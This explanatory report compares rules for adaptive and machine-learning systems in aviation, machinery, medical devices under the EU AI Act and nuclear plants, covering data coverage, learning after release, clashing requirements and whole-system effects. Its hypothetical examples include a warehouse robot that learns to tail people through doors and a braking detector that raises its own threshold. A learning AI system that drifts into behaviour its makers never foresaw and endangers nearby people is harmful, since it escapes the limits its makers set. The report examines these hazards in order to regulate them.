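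EASA asks for data that are both complete and representative. Complete data sufficiently cover the whole operational design domain, while representative data contain each condition about as often as it occurs in service. One dataset may not be able to satisfy both. Suppose a runway detector is designed to work in snow, and snow covers the runway in 1 landing in 1,000. A representative set of 10,000 images would include about ten with snow. By the rule of three, developers need about 300 snowy images without a miss to show that the detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of snowy runways. A representative set would need about 300,000 images to include that many.

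They can avoid this by collecting extra images of snow, reporting results for each condition, and weighting those results by how often each condition occurs to estimate overall performance. They still need the separate results because the weighted average can hide a problem with snow. If the detector missed 1 per cent of clear runways and 10 per cent of snowy ones, its weighted average would be only 1.009 per cent.

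The concept paper covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze, so it excludes models that keep learning in use. When the operating conditions drift, an airline has to stop using the component in the new conditions or wait for a new approved version.

### The state of the aviation rules

EASA is turning its ideas into regulation in two steps. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The agency opened it for three months of public comment in late 2025, as Unmanned Airspace reported, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The work may change many existing rules, and EASA lists those on air taxis, pilot licensing, air traffic management and airports among them. The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works in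 a team with them. More autonomous systems would depend more heavily on complete requirements, because nobody would be on hand to notice an unforeseen situation.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, are writing a joint companion industry standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It is meant to describe a development process that regulators can accept as evidence, much as existing standards do for conventional aircraft software. The two bodies were still drafting it in 2025 and had limited the first edition to models trained before use. Until regulators recognise a finished edition, a manufacturer has to agree its approach with the regulator for each project.

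### Machinery that changes its own behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It is legally binding on manufacturers of products such as industrial robots, and it deals directly with machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic".

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale and arise from the way the machine is intended to evolve. The regulation also sets limits on the control system.

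- The machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.
- The machine must be able to record data on safety-related decisions by its software, and someone must keep those data for a year.

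The second limit supplies the requirement that was missing for the braking detector that adjusted its own threshold. If a threshold above 0.35 is hazardous, the software must not learn a higher one, however drivers behave. Like the tested ranges discussed earlier, this limit suits a threshold better than a neural network's weights.

The duty to assess risk covers only evolution that the manufacturer intended and could foresee. A warehouse robot might learn to save time by following people closely through automatic doors. If the manufacturer did not foresee that, the risk assessment would not include the hazard. The limit on movement space would not prevent it either, because the robot is allowed to use the doors. After an injury, the recorded data could help investigators reconstruct what happened.

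An independent body, not just the manufacturer, has to assess machine learning that performs a safety function in a self-evolving system. But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A manufacturer could argue that the rule doesn't cover a network frozen before sale, because the network evolved only during training. That reading fits the ordinary meaning of the term, but it would exempt most current products, including ones whose requirements nobody has fully specified.

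### Feedback loops and planned changes in the AI Act

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that a sector agency sets the rules for adaptive medical software in the United States, while the EU covers continual learning in the AI Act. The Act's duties on adaptation apply to high-risk systems, which can include medical software.

Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. This rule would cover a hospital system that learned continuously from its own patients.

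The rule less clearly covers the hospital alarm from the earlier example, whose developer retrained it between releases. Each version was fixed in use, so the developer could argue that the system did not "continue to learn". Article 10, on data, helps to close this gap because it applies regardless of when learning takes place. It requires developers to examine training data for possible biases, especially where outputs influence inputs for future operations. EASA included the same duty in a comparison of its own objectives with the Act. A developer who took Article 10 seriously would have to ask which patients doctors had treated because of the alarm.

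Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider fixed it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, but the article doesn't set out a protocol with acceptance criteria, rules for test data and an impact assessment. A manufacturer that sells in both markets could base its European documentation on its FDA plan.

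The exemption in Article 43 requires changes to both the system and its performance to be fixed in advance. On a natural reading, it would not cover retraining that unexpectedly gave the patient monitor a new ability, even if the provider had planned the retraining, though the provider would have to notice the ability to know that the exemption didn't apply.

The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product safety law.

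### Clashes and properties of the whole

These rules contain less about clashes between requirements than about change. Article 9 of the AI Act, the closest to a general rule on clashes, requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact and to strike an appropriate balance in meeting them. It doesn't help a provider decide which requirement should take priority. The FDA's question about gains and losses is more concrete, but it covers only measures of performance.

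Two requirements in the Machinery Regulation can conflict. Suppose a robot arm swings towards a worker and can avoid her only by moving briefly outside its defined movement space. The rule on movement space forbids this, but the duty to protect people near the machine requires it. The manufacturer could define a larger space for emergencies, but would then have to keep people out of that space too.

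The rules cover whole-system properties mainly within a single product. The FDA asks manufacturers to test a changed model with the hardware and other devices it works with. EASA starts from a safety assessment of the wider system. The Machinery Regulation treats several machines that work under common control as one machine, so somebody is responsible for the assembly. But if two companies' robots share a warehouse without common control, the rule on assemblies makes neither manufacturer responsible for the traffic between the robots.

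Hospitals have the same problem with alarms. Suppose a nurse looks after two patients, each connected to six devices, and each device's plan permits two false alarms a day. The nurse could face 24 false alarms a day even if every device stayed within its plan. None of the six manufacturers has a requirement that limits the total. The AI Act will require providers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. That could reveal the problem, but only after the hospital has installed the devices.

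FDA plans may also allow different versions of a model at different hospitals. Each version may be safer for local patients, but a nurse who works at two hospitals could learn to trust an alarm at one and then rely on it too much at the other. A manufacturer that tested each version separately would not find this problem.

### Risk trade-offs in nuclear plants

Adelard's study for the UK nuclear regulator treats trade-offs between risks as a matter for the whole system. It discusses them among the measures for dealing with AI failures, alongside human and automated supervision, and separately from the properties of the AI component. It also recommends examining the whole system before analysing the component's hazards.

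One use Adelard suggests, a robot that works in areas too dangerous for people, shows why the order matters. The figures here are invented. A person who inspects a contaminated room receives a radiation dose of 1 millisievert per visit. A robot avoids that dose, but on 1 visit in 400 it damages a pipe, and the repair team receives a combined 100 millisieverts. The robot therefore causes an average dose of 0.25 millisieverts per visit, a quarter of what a person would receive. An engineer who looked only at the component might reject the robot for damaging pipes. At the level of the plant, the robot reduces the total dose as long as it damages a pipe on fewer than 1 visit in 100.

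The plant needs more than the average to decide whether to use the robot, because the robot moves the risk from inspectors to repair workers, and a damaged pipe might release radioactive material outside the building. It therefore needs separate limits on the dose to any one person and on releases, as well as a comparison of totals. It also has to record the assumed rate of 1 in 400 and check it in operation, because the decision depends on that rate.

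Adelard is sceptical of learning in use because engineers would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe. It considers this "likely to be infeasible in most cases", so it generally assumes a model trained before deployment. The FDA's approach partly addresses the problem. If every update has to pass a fixed test before it reaches patients, engineers need to assess only the versions that pass. But the test takes time and fresh data, so the system receives frequent updates rather than learning continuously. Updates can also introduce problems that the test doesn't check for.

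| Rule or document | Change after release | Clashes | Whole-system properties | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Allows planned changes that pass a fixed protocol | Asks about losses on one measure from gains on another | Asks about hardware, other software and connected devices | Optional; binding on the manufacturer once authorised |
| EASA learning assurance | Covers frozen models; leaves out learning in use | Leaves priorities to the applicant | Starts from a safety assessment of the wider system | Concept paper; first regulatory proposal published in 2025 |
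| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | First edition limited to models trained before use | Leaves priorities to the applicant | Relies on existing aviation processes for the wider system | Still in draft in 2025 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Limits what a self-evolving machine may alter | Sets no general rule | Covers machines under common control | Law; due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Requires action on feedback loops; exempts changes fixed in advance from a new assessment | Asks for an appropriate balance between its requirements | Requires analysis of interactions with other AI systems where relevant | Law; high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
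| Adelard's study for the UK nuclear regulator | Considers assurance of continuous learning infeasible in most cases | Treats risk trade-offs as a matter for the whole system | Recommends analysing the whole system before the component | Advice only |
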